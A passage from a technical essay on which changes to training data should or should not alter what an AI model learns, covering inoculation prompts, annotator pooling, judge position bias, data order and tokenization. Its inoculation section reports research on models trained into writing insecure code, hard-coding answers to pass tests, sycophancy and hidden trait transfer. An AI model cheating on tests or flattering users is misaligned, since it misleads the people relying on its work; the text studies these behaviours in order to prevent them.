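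Adding a prompt about loving owls to the training data prevented the transfer, and so did the shorter paraphrase "You really love owls". But a prompt about hating owls also prevented it, while one about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model learns to give more weight to the word "owl". If so, a prompt containing the word can account for the pattern in the numbers, whatever it says about owls. These were preliminary experiments on one animal.

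If a developer wants a model to learn to write random numbers, the owl-loving model's lists are equivalent to any others, so training on either should give the same result. It doesn't, and that is a failure of invariance. The insecure-code result is not such a failure, because the same program means something different when a teacher has asked for it.

### Changing the meaning or only the words

Training on the same responses should have a different effect when a new prompt changes what they mean, for instance by making them something the user requested, or part of a game instead of sincere answers. Rewording the prompt without changing the request should not change the effect.

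We can make this distinction more precise by treating a response as evidence about its writer. Nadaf describes a theory of emergent misalignment in which training does something similar, so that bad code changes the model's picture of the kind of author it is imitating. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious, and that malicious programmers leave a security hole in 80% of their programs and well-meaning ones in 2%. Finding a hole then raises the probability that the programmer is malicious from 1% to 29%. But if the user asked for a hole, well-meaning programmers might also include one 80% of the time, and the probability would stay at 1%. In this sense, a change to the prompt changes a response's meaning if it changes how strongly the response favors one kind of writer over another, so replacing "for my class" with "for a course I teach" does not change the meaning.

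The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is a borderline case. The user still hasn't asked for insecure code and would still be harmed by it. But the instruction gives the assistant a role to play, so the code is weaker evidence of the assistant's own intentions. The effect of training should therefore depend on the instruction, though a well-meaning assistant arguably shouldn't play that role with an unsuspecting user. Inoculation also carries a practical risk, since Wichers and colleagues found that it made two of six models more willing to follow requests for the bad behavior. Where possible, a developer should choose an instruction that a well-meaning assistant could follow, such as a request for teaching examples.

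For the cheating programs, Wichers and colleagues used another borderline prompt, in which they told the model that its code would be judged on passing the test shown. On its own, this hardly changes the request, because anyone who supplies a test wants the code to pass it, and hard-coding the answer would still be cheating. But they added that the test should pass "even if this means not writing a general solution". An honest programmer might then hard-code the answer, so this clause changes the meaning of the request. The clause should therefore change the effect of training, but the rest of the prompt should hardly change it.

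### Inoculation prompts that mean the same

Both October 2025 papers contain evidence that training is sensitive to wording as well as meaning. Tan and colleagues found that "You are malicious" was almost completely effective against misalignment from insecure code, while "You are evil" had much less effect. The two may not be equivalent here, because "malicious" is the usual word for harmful software.

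A result from Wichers and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy is harder to explain. They trained a small model to praise users for their solutions to math problems, using only correct solutions. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made the model less likely to agree with wrong solutions later. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" greatly weakened this effect. The model did nothing but respond in this task, so the narrower meaning of "respond" doesn't easily explain the difference.

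Grant and colleagues' results also suggest that exact wording matters. The sycophancy score of 5.6 was an average over nine prompts, each used alone for a whole training run. When they drew from three prompts at random during a run, the score was 41.1. If only the shared request mattered, mixing the prompts should have protected about as well as using one. But this sensitivity is not universal: O'Brien and colleagues drew from 64 paraphrases of an inoculation prompt, and their model gave less risky advice than the one trained with the new token.

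Developers should therefore not assume that training is invariant to rewording an inoculation prompt. To check, they can compare models trained with different paraphrases of the prompt, using enough random seeds to separate the effect of wording from chance. They should also test each model under prompts that resemble or contradict the inoculation prompt, since these can bring back a trait that ordinary test questions miss.

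## Changing which annotators gave the labels

Preference datasets often record who gave each label. If a developer permutes those names and leaves the labels where they are, only the bookkeeping changes. If other people from the same population label the same comparisons, the labels can differ by chance. A different kind of annotator, such as doctors instead of crowdworkers or one AI judge instead of another, may apply a different standard.

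### Pooled training ignores names

In social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, a voting rule is anonymous if any two voters can swap ballots without changing the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes this as a standard requirement in democratic settings. Training on pooled comparisons meets this requirement because the loss doesn't depend on who gave each label. If 60 of 100 annotators choose response X over response Y, and p is the predicted probability that X wins, the comparison adds −60 log p − 40 log(1 − p) to the loss, regardless of which 60 chose X.

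Renaming annotators keeps each person's labels together. Pooled training also meets a stronger condition: it gives the same result even if someone shuffles the names separately for every comparison, so that nobody can tell which labels came from the same person. Some methods are invariant to renaming but not to this shuffling, such as fitting a reward model to each annotator's labels and taking the median of the models.

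*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) analyzes how pooled training affects the annotators themselves. In its setting, a model chooses between two options, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the chosen option. A person's welfare is the utility gained compared with the model choosing at random. The paper proves that everyone fares exactly as well, on average, as if the model answered each query by picking one of its annotators at random and copying that person's choice. The effect of training therefore depends on the data only through the label frequencies for each query.

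For example, suppose the only feature is length, and two equally common queries each offer a long answer and one that is 100 words shorter. Annotators choose the long answer 90% of the time on one query and 50% on the other. Because the difference in length is the same, the model chooses the long answer 70% of the time on both. Someone who gains one point from each long answer then averages 0.2 points per query above chance, the same as if the model copied a randomly chosen annotator on each query.

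The proof assumes that users ask the same mix of queries as in training, and that training has reached a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. It also assumes that the features stay fixed, which is a stronger assumption because fine-tuning a language model usually changes its internal features. When they change, the result is only an approximation.

### Equal treatment needs more than anonymity

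The usual argument for anonymity is that it treats people equally. If the trained model changes when two annotators exchange all their labels, then one person's opinion counted for more than the other's, and a difference in name doesn't justify that.

However, anonymity alone doesn't give annotators equal influence. Voters in an election typically all judge the same candidates, but Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that each annotator sees only a small part of the data, that nothing guarantees who labels what, and that the annotators may not represent the wider population. When training pools the labels, someone who gives 900 has nine times the weight of someone who gives 100. To correct this, a developer could divide the weight of each label by the number of labels its annotator gave. This requires knowing which labels came from the same annotator,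 so equal treatment supports invariance to renaming annotators but can count against invariance to shuffling labels among them.

Conitzer and colleagues also question whether democratic norms apply to AI feedback at all. Anonymity rules out weighted voting, but some evaluators are more experienced than others, and some influence each other, so their judgments aren't independent evidence. The drawback is clearest when a question has a right answer. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, so it would be better to follow the first annotator alone.

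### Two annotators and one average

Pooling also discards information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably recover the average reward of even two annotators from their pooled comparisons. The error can be arbitrarily large, even with unlimited data and only two responses.

The proof constructs two pairs of annotators whose pooled data is the same. In the first pair, each annotator prefers X to Y 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each has a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the average is also 0.41. In the second pair, one annotator prefers X 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%. X still wins 60% of the pooled comparisons, but the reward differences are 6.91 and −1.38, which average 2.76.

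An algorithm that sees only the 60% must return the same estimate in both cases. If it returns the midpoint, 1.58, it is off by 1.18 in each case. With more extreme annotators, at 99.9999% and 20.0001%, the pooled figure is still 60% but the average difference is 6.21, so the error is larger.

Pooling labels from two equally weighted annotators at least identifies the response with the higher average reward, but pooling labels from three may not. Suppose one annotator prefers response X to response Y 99.9% of the time, and two others each prefer X 20% of the time. X wins only 47% of the pooled comparisons, although its average reward is 1.38 higher. A larger group with a mild preference can outvote a minority with an arbitrarily strong one, because a person's labels can't be more than 100% in favor of X.

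Whether this is a defect depends on what the rewards measure. A large Bradley–Terry reward difference may come from careful labeling instead of a strong preference. The average reward is a sensible target only if one point of reward reflects roughly the same strength of preference for every annotator.

The theorem also applies only to algorithms that receive no information about who gave which label. If each annotator had judged the pair many times and the labels were still grouped by person, a developer could see the 99.9% and the 20.1%. The developer wouldn't need anyone's name, so they could recover the average without favoring anyone. In practice, people rarely judge the same pair repeatedly, so the developer would have to estimate each person's preferences from their labels on other responses.

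### Strategic labeling

Annotators who know that their labels affect the model may not label honestly. A method is strategyproof if no one can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is strategyproof in their setting if annotators always choose the option they prefer, but not if their choices are noisy. If two annotators each honestly choose X 60% of the time, one of them can raise the pooled rate to 80% by always choosing X. An annotator who already chooses X every time can't raise the rate any further.

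Exaggeration is more effective when separate reward models are averaged than when the labels are pooled. Suppose one of the two annotators pretends to prefer X 99.9% of the time. The pooled preference for X rises to 80%, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.38, but the average of the two separately fitted differences rises from 0.41 to 3.66. Pooling limits one annotator's effect on the reward, which keeps it from registering a strong minority preference but also restricts how much a dishonest annotator can achieve.

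*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods that keep annotators' labels separate. One maximizes a cautious estimate of the annotators' average welfare, and the other, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the welfare of the worst-off annotator. Neither is strategyproof. With the first, a single dishonest annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, this annotator strongly disagrees with the others and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

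They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. They treat training as an election and use a classical theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

As a compromise, they fit a reward model to each annotator, take the median of each parameter, and choose a policy that does well under cautious estimates of those medians. Suppose three annotators put weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 3 on formality. If the third claims a weight of 30, the mean jumps from 1.2 to 10.2, but the median stays at 0.5. Estimation errors leave some incentive to lie, which shrinks as each annotator labels more comparisons. This guarantee holds only if the policy can adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for text because more detail usually means more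 length. The median also ignores how strongly the third annotator prefers formality, even when that preference is sincere.

Dai and Fleisig consider strategic labeling a less pressing problem than strategic voting in elections, because there are so many possible responses and the result is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. They cite research on classifiers in which around 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to affect the result substantially. They suspect that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are more common problems. This seems right for a large pool of independent crowdworkers, but it is less reassuring if one contractor supplies a tenth of the labels and gives all its staff the same instructions.

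### Weights and limits on harm

A developer who records which annotator gave each label can give some annotators' labels more weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that choosing the weights separately for each query can reproduce any weighted average of the annotators' preferences, whereas equal weights can produce at most one outcome. For the annotators at 99.9% and 20.1%, giving the first about 93% of the weight would recover the average reward difference of 2.76. But the developer would have to know both annotators' preferences to calculate that weight.

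Annotators can't use their labels to change weights that the developer fixes in advance, such as triple weight for doctors on medical questions. If software instead learns the weights from how often people agree with their colleagues, annotators can gain influence by giving the answers they expect others to give. Fixed weights give power to whoever sets them, but Wojtowicz and colleagues note that choosing who joins the labeling pool already sets weights implicitly in pooled training.

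Another option is to maximize average welfare while keeping every person or group at or above a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. They tested the idea on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences over chatbot responses, using 2,387 annotators. Pooled training left some of them worse off than random choices would have. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare somewhat, because of a small number of people whose floors were binding.

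A floor can also reward exaggeration. Suppose one annotator prefers Y to X by 2 points, and everyone else wants the model always to choose X. Always choosing X leaves this person 1 point worse off than a coin toss would, so a floor of −1 allows it. But if the annotator claims to prefer Y by 20 points, the model can choose X at most 55% of the time. Setting each floor as a fraction of the most that person could gain removes the incentive to inflate every preference by the same factor. Annotators could still benefit by claiming to care only about the issues on which the model chooses what they don't want.

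### Other people from the same population

Replacing annotators at random can't leave the result exactly the same, but the effect should shrink as the number of annotators grows. If 60% of a population prefers X to Y, a majority of five randomly chosen people will prefer Y 32% of the time. With 101 people, this happens about 2% of the time. More labels from the same five people don't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of people.

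The effect of replacing annotators also depends on how they disagree. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from four datasets. In those on kidney allocation and food donations, people differed mostly in how strong their preferences were. In Community Alignment and a dataset of trolley problems, they also disagreed about which option was better, so replacing annotators is more likely to reverse a verdict in those two datasets.

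Even the same people don't always give the same labels, as the earlier examples of greetings and reactor requests showed. This inconsistency doesn't simply average out, because consistent and inconsistent annotators give systematically different ratings. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harmfulness ratings that included the reactor requests, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating annotators as exchangeable gives unstable judgments too much weight.

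However, an annotator who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so the correlation might partly reflect ratings at the upper end of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it when hiring.

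### A different kind of annotator

Annotators can also be consistent and still judge different things. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal this, since each person would give the same answers again. If the developer had one meaning in mind, the remedy is clearer instructions. Averaging the labels would only mix the three meanings.

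AI judges raise the same issue, because developers often treat the choice of judge as a technical detail. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this choice. The researchers used GRPO to train versions of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five different judges, giving each judge the same rubrics and instructions. GPT-4o mini then graded the trained models on the English part of HealthBench. Because GPT-4o mini was also one of the five judges, GLM-5.3-Flash regraded most of the answers.

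| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |

The untrained model scored 0.257, so training with the best judge improved the score about twice as much as training with the worst. Qwen3-4B, a version of the same model that its developer had already tuned, scored 0.307, above the result for one judge and below those for the other four. With the second grader, GPT-4o mini no longer led DeepSeek, but the gap between the best and worst judges remained.

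The choice of judge also affected the length of the trained model's answers. In a test on 1,000 of the prompts, 97% of answers from the model trained with gpt-oss-120b reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 16% from the model trained with Gemini and 4% from the untrained model.

Some of the disagreement came from how strictly the judges applied explicit criteria. One rubric required responses to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. GPT-4o mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to a response that argued the opposite, while a newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. Across 25,600 responses, the two judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter, and GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. If its ratings had all been higher by the same amount, GRPO would have removed the difference by subtracting the group mean. But when a response that breaks the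 rubric gets 4.99, one that follows it can score at most 0.01 higher.

Averaging the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek gave a score of 0.307, between the scores for each judge alone. Liu, Harrington and colleagues improved this to 0.347 by also ignoring the roughly 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, and more weight on whichever judge was more confident, the score was 0.364. They warn that ignoring disputed responses could remove cases in which only one judge notices a safety problem. Pooling has a similar problem, since it can't reflect a strong minority preference.

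These results may be quite noisy. On the 1,000-prompt test, slightly relaxing the cutoff for ignoring a response, from 0.30 to 0.35, lowered the score from 0.330 to 0.273, a bigger change than the whole range across judges in the table. On science questions, average accuracy over five training runs ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the judge. But when the researchers tested one model per judge with ten orderings of the answer choices, the range was only 36.1% to 38.4%, and the untrained model scored 37.0%.

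### When a different annotator should make a difference

Developers should require invariance to renaming annotators, except where recorded qualifications bear on the question. Two doctors should then be interchangeable, even if a doctor and a layperson are not. Developers should not require invariance to shuffling names between labels, because it prevents them from correcting for unequal workloads or noticing that one group loses on every issue. Pooling labels without tracking who gave them is still a reasonable default if annotators broadly agree, or if the developer has more reason to worry about manipulation than about neglecting minorities.

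When annotators come from the same population, an algorithm can satisfy the requirement only approximately. A developer can test this by dividing the annotators at random into two halves, training a reward model on each half's labels for the same comparisons, and measuring how often the two models rank new responses differently. Dividing the labels instead would put the same people in both halves and make the algorithm look less sensitive to the choice of annotators than it is.

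If the feedback is meant to represent what a population wants, the result of training should change when a different population supplies it. If judges instead apply a rubric, the rubric is supposed to set the standard, so replacing one competent judge with another should have little effect. Before training, a developer can have several judges score the same groups of responses and compare their rankings within each group. Where the rankings differ, people can check which judge applied the rubric correctly, and rewrite any criterion that can reasonably be read in more than one way.

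## Changing the order of options, examples and training stages

A judge reads one response before the other, an optimizer processes one example before the next, and a developer runs one training stage before another. These three kinds of order need different treatment, and the correct treatment is harder to achieve for some than for others. All three can seem irrelevant, because changing the order doesn't change the content of the feedback.

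### Which response comes first

If a judge chooses response A when A comes first, it should still choose A when A comes second. This is equivariance, because the chosen position must change when the order does. The Bradley–Terry model has this property because swapping the responses reverses the sign of the reward difference, and the logistic function then changes the probability of choosing the first response from p to 1 − p. A reward model that scores each response separately is unaffected by their order, but a judge that reads both in one prompt may favor one position.

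In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open models as judges. Depending on the judge, swapping the order of the two responses changed the winner in 31–50% of 534 pairs from the benchmark JudgeBench and in 17–38% of pairs from another benchmark, MT-Bench. Repeating the original order on 100 pairs changed no verdicts, so the changes came from the swap, not randomness. When the verdict stayed the same after the swap, it matched JudgeBench's reference answer 60–69% of the time. When the verdict changed, exactly one of the two verdicts was right, so the judge's accuracy over both orders was 50%.

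*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the same kind of inconsistency on 1,120 pairs of answers. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Random verdicts unaffected by position would be inconsistent at most two thirds of the time, even with ties allowed, so Llama must often have favored one position.

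The direction of the bias varies too. On a dataset of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on position. Haiku chose the second summary in 794 of them and the first in one. GPT-4o mini also favored the second position, in 273 of 329 such cases. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract it on another.

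In some settings the bias is small. When judges ranked five responses at a time for *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if position had no effect. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position matters most when the responses are close in quality. This is common in training, where the responses being compared often come from the same model.

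### Judging both orders

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, accept the verdict if the two judgments agree and record a tie if they don't, as the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. This makes the combined verdict equivariant, because swapping the responses only changes which order is judged first. It also doubles the number of judgments.

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders also makes preferences look weaker if the judge favors whichever response comes first. Suppose A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, and the judge adds 2 points to the first response. A then wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 61%. An unbiased judge would choose A 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to the averaged verdicts would learn a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. If the judge reports probabilities,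 the developer can instead average A's log-odds, which are 3 and −1, and recover the correct gap of 1. This works only if the bias adds the same amount to the first response's log-odds in both orders.

Showing each pair once in a random order gives the same 61% on average with half as many judgments. The individual labels are noisier, but the developer can label twice as many pairs with the same number of judgments. The developer must avoid an order that depends on the source of the responses. If the newer model's response always comes first, a judge's bias toward the first position becomes a bias toward the newer model, and collecting more data does not remove it.

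Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from a judge's internal activations during the first reading. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, their predictor assigned the higher risk to the pair that flipped 62–85% of the time on JudgeBench. A developer could repeat only the risky comparisons, although Shaik and colleagues didn't measure how much computation this would save. Another approach is to reward the judge for consistent verdicts during training.

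### Two gradient steps

The order of training examples matters because each update changes the parameters at which the next one is calculated. Take two batches, A and B, and a step size η. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of their losses at the starting parameters θ₀, and let H_A and H_B be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how the gradients vary with the parameters.

A step on A leads to θ₀ − ηg_A. At that point, B's gradient is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. A step on B therefore leads to

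θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

In the opposite order, the last term is η²H_A g_B. Everything else is the same, so

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

with an error proportional to η³ if the losses are smooth enough. The difference is small when the step size is small, when the losses have little curvature, or when a step on one batch hardly changes the gradient of the other. It is zero if the batches are identical.

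For example, suppose the model has one parameter, which starts at 0. Batch A has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and batch B has ½(θ + 1)², so A pulls the parameter toward 1 and B pulls it toward −1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, training on A and then B gives −0.01, and the opposite order gives 0.01, so the later batch has slightly more influence. With η = 0.01, the gap shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0002. Order matters here even though the two batches have the same curvature. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) makes the same point for losses with many parameters, where order can matter even when the two curvature matrices commute.

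This analysis assumes that the optimizer has no memory. Optimizers with momentum, such as AdamW, move along a running average of recent gradients. With the usual decay rate of 0.9, a gradient has a tenth of its effect immediately and the rest over later steps. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculates that after 16 steps the first gradient has had 81.5% of its effect and the last 10%. The effect of order within those steps is therefore generally proportional to η, not η², so halving the step size halves it rather than quartering it. Independent reshuffling lets these effects partly cancel over a longer run.

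### Shuffled data and random seeds

Training runs on the same data differ when their random seeds differ, so seed variation is a natural baseline for measuring the effect of order. A developer can train several models in one fixed order with different seeds, then several in different orders, and compare how much the models vary within each group. Many training programs use one seed for both shuffling and all other randomness, so the developer has to separate the two.

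*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the data order, the initial weights, or both in models with 300 million parameters, training five models for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0072 when only the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Reordering the data therefore affected the final loss about as much as starting from different random weights. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The observed value was lower, but five runs per condition are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

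Order can matter far more in fine-tuning on very little data. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, fine-tuned three models to translate English into three languages. They drew ten sets of 100 examples and trained on each set in ten different orders, then did the same with sets of 500. Order accounted for 53–94% of the variance in translation scores. If the choice of examples had no effect, we would expect order to account for about 91% of the variance rather than all of it, because some noise would remain in each set's average score. The upper end of the observed range is close to that. However, each order also had its own random seed, which may have affected other parts of training.

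In one example, the model first saw the Filipino word for "prayer" at step 91 and later wrote it wrongly in 253 of 1,012 test translations. With a different order, it saw the word at step 14 and didn't make this mistake.

Safety measurements also vary between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, the same data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. If the score differed by 0.05 after the data was reordered, a developer couldn't conclude from one pair of runs that the new order caused the difference.

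Sweeney shows how this noise can mislead a comparison. He trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an even mix and a 70/30 mix of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles of each. At the two higher learning rates, comparing one run of each mix gave the opposite sign from the average difference 33% and 44% of the time. At the lower of those two rates, Sweeney's formula implies a reliable comparison would need about 65 shuffles per mix. Larger effects are easier to establish. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) repeated a self-training method with nine shuffles across two models, and every run beat its baseline.

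An algorithm can easily be made invariant to the order of the examples in the file by shuffling them at random, since the file order then doesn't affect the distribution over trained models. The result of a single run still depends on its shuffle, and only more runs, smaller steps or more data reduce that dependence.

### Curricula

A curriculum deliberately orders the training examples, for instance by putting easy ones before hard ones. If the algorithm itself sorts them by a measure of difficulty, the result still doesn't depend on their original order in the file.

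The two-step formula can also help choose a curriculum. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, multiplies the predicted difference between the two orders by the gradient of the loss on some target data. The sign of the result predicts which order will do better on the target. After one step on each of two datasets, the prediction was right for 98.1% of comparisons in supervised fine-tuning and 98.9% in DPO. After 20 steps on each, it was right for 73.1% and 72.2%, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate test on pretraining data, it was right only 57.1% of the time after 20 steps with AdamW, the optimizer that developers use most often.

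The target could be a set of safety examples, so that the method searches for the order that best preserves safe behavior. Simpler rules, such as ordering examples from easy to hard, may not work. Flores and colleagues found no strong evidence that easy-to-hard ordering explained why some of their shuffles did better than others.

### When training stages commute

With KL-penalized training, two whole stages can be exchangeable even though two gradient steps are not. Suppose the developer trains on a reward r₁ until the policy reaches the exact optimum, then makes that policy the new reference model and trains on r₂. The closed-form solution gives

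π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r₁/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r₂/β) ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The exponential factors multiply, so their order doesn't matter, and the result is the same as training once on the sum of the rewards. If the two rewards have different values of β, each must keep its own value when the stages trade places.

If the second stage keeps π₀ as its reference, its optimum is π₀ · exp(r₂/β), which does not depend on r₁. Take the earlier example of three equally likely responses, with β = 1. Let r₁ be 1, 0 and −1, and let r₂ be 0, 1 and 0.

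| Procedure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated reference, either order | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
| Fixed reference, r₁ then r₂ | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| Fixed reference, r₂ then r₁ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Stopping early can also make the order matter. Suppose one reward favors A over B by 1 point, the other favors B over A by 1 point, and each stage stops as soon as its preferred response reaches a probability of 60%. Exact training would end at 50% in either order, but with early stopping, the response preferred in the last stage always ends at 60%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. Changing the order of stages that stop at a set distance generally changes the final policy.

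The order-independence follows from the interpretation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022), in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Bayesian updating on two pieces of evidence gives the same posterior in either order. But multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. If a second stage repeats the first stage's feedback, the factor exp(r₁/β) enters twice, and the resulting policy is the same as if the developer had halved β.

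### Reordering real stages

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove the same result for DPO, IPO and similar methods, provided that each stage updates the reference, reaches its optimum and has enough data to determine it. They then tested it on four small models, using IPO and nine sources of preference data. For sets of three, six and nine sources, they trained on the sources in three different orders and measured how strongly each model favored the better response in 512 held-out pairs. The differences between orders were never more than twice the average difference between runs with the same order and different seeds, so order may have had some effect, but not one much larger than that of changing the seed. All nine sources came from a single dataset, UltraFeedback, so they probably agreed about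 what makes a response good.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on comparisons for two conflicting objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained in both orders and updated the reference model between stages. The table shows how much more strongly each trained model favored the preferred responses than the original model did. This margin is β times the change in the log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses. If the stages combined exactly as predicted, the margin after both would equal the sum of the margins from training on each objective alone.

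| Training | Helpfulness margin | Harmlessness margin |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.731 | −0.362 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.508 | 0.925 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 0.223 | 0.563 |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.228 | 0.609 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.283 | 0.707 |

Bhandari and colleagues emphasize that harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, from 0.731 to 0.228. Most of this loss came from the conflict between the objectives, not from the later stage overriding the earlier one, and would have happened in either order. The margin was also low, at 0.283, when helpfulness came last, and both figures are close to the sum.

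The agreement was weaker on a different safety dataset, where the harmlessness margin was 16.9 when that objective came first and 13.2 when it came last. We would expect the opposite if recent training always dominated. Each order had only one run, so we cannot compare these gaps with the variation between seeds.

Swapping stages of different kinds changes the result even in theory. Supervised fine-tuning has no reference model, and its exact optimum is the distribution of the example responses, whatever the model did before. Reinforcement learning as the second stage would multiply that distribution by exp(r/β), whereas supervised fine-tuning as the second stage would erase the effect of the reward. Real training doesn't erase everything, but the order still matters. In *SRFT* (2025), supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning gave worse results than the usual order on all the reasoning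 benchmarks.

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, found a similar problem with distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities on text the student writes. Reinforcement learning brought a 4-billion-parameter student to an average accuracy of 38.5% on mathematics and science questions, within 3.6 points of its teacher. Distillation from that teacher then lowered the student's accuracy to 28.4%, even though its probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. But a student that began with brief supervised fine-tuning reached 35.4% under distillation and didn't regress.

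Saving compute is another reason for the usual order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends doing as much as possible with supervised fine-tuning, which is stable and takes little compute, before using reinforcement learning, which has to generate whole responses to learn from.

### Monday's feedback and Friday's

Suppose annotators compare responses all week, applying the same standard throughout. It would be arbitrary for Friday's comparisons to count more than Monday's just because the optimizer processed them last. A comparison's date, like its annotator's name, should not affect its weight. Shuffling the week's data together satisfies this requirement, and training in stages with an updated reference approximately satisfies it.

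But later feedback sometimes corrects earlier feedback. On Monday, annotators might prefer an answer that recommends a certain drug, then reject the same answer on Friday after learning that regulators have withdrawn the drug. Friday's judgment should replace Monday's. If the two are equally strong, however, commuting stages add them together, so they cancel out and leave the model as likely to recommend the drug as it was before training.

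Training on the newest feedback last is a poor way to make it override older feedback. The step size and stopping point determine how much it overrides, whether or not anyone intended a correction, and it may weaken older lessons that are still valid. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, the later objective sometimes even strengthened the earlier one. Deleting or relabeling the judgments that no longer apply is more reliable. If the standard changes gradually, the developer can give older comparisons less weight, at a rate chosen in advance.

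A developer should require that reordering feedback of the same kind change the result no more than changing the random seed does, but should let the algorithm use recorded dates. This requirement doesn't cover swapping the order of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because imitating examples and improving on them are different tasks. A developer should also require, without exception, that a judge's comparisons be equivariant, meaning that swapping two responses doesn't change which one the judge prefers, because their order isn't meant to convey anything.

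## Splitting the same text into different tokens

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Different sequences of tokens can often spell the same text. In the Qwen2.5 vocabulary, for instance, "The" is one token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too. An annotator sees the same word either way, so the choice of tokens carries no information about the quality of a response, but it can still change what the model learns from the annotator's judgment.

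### Many encodings of one string

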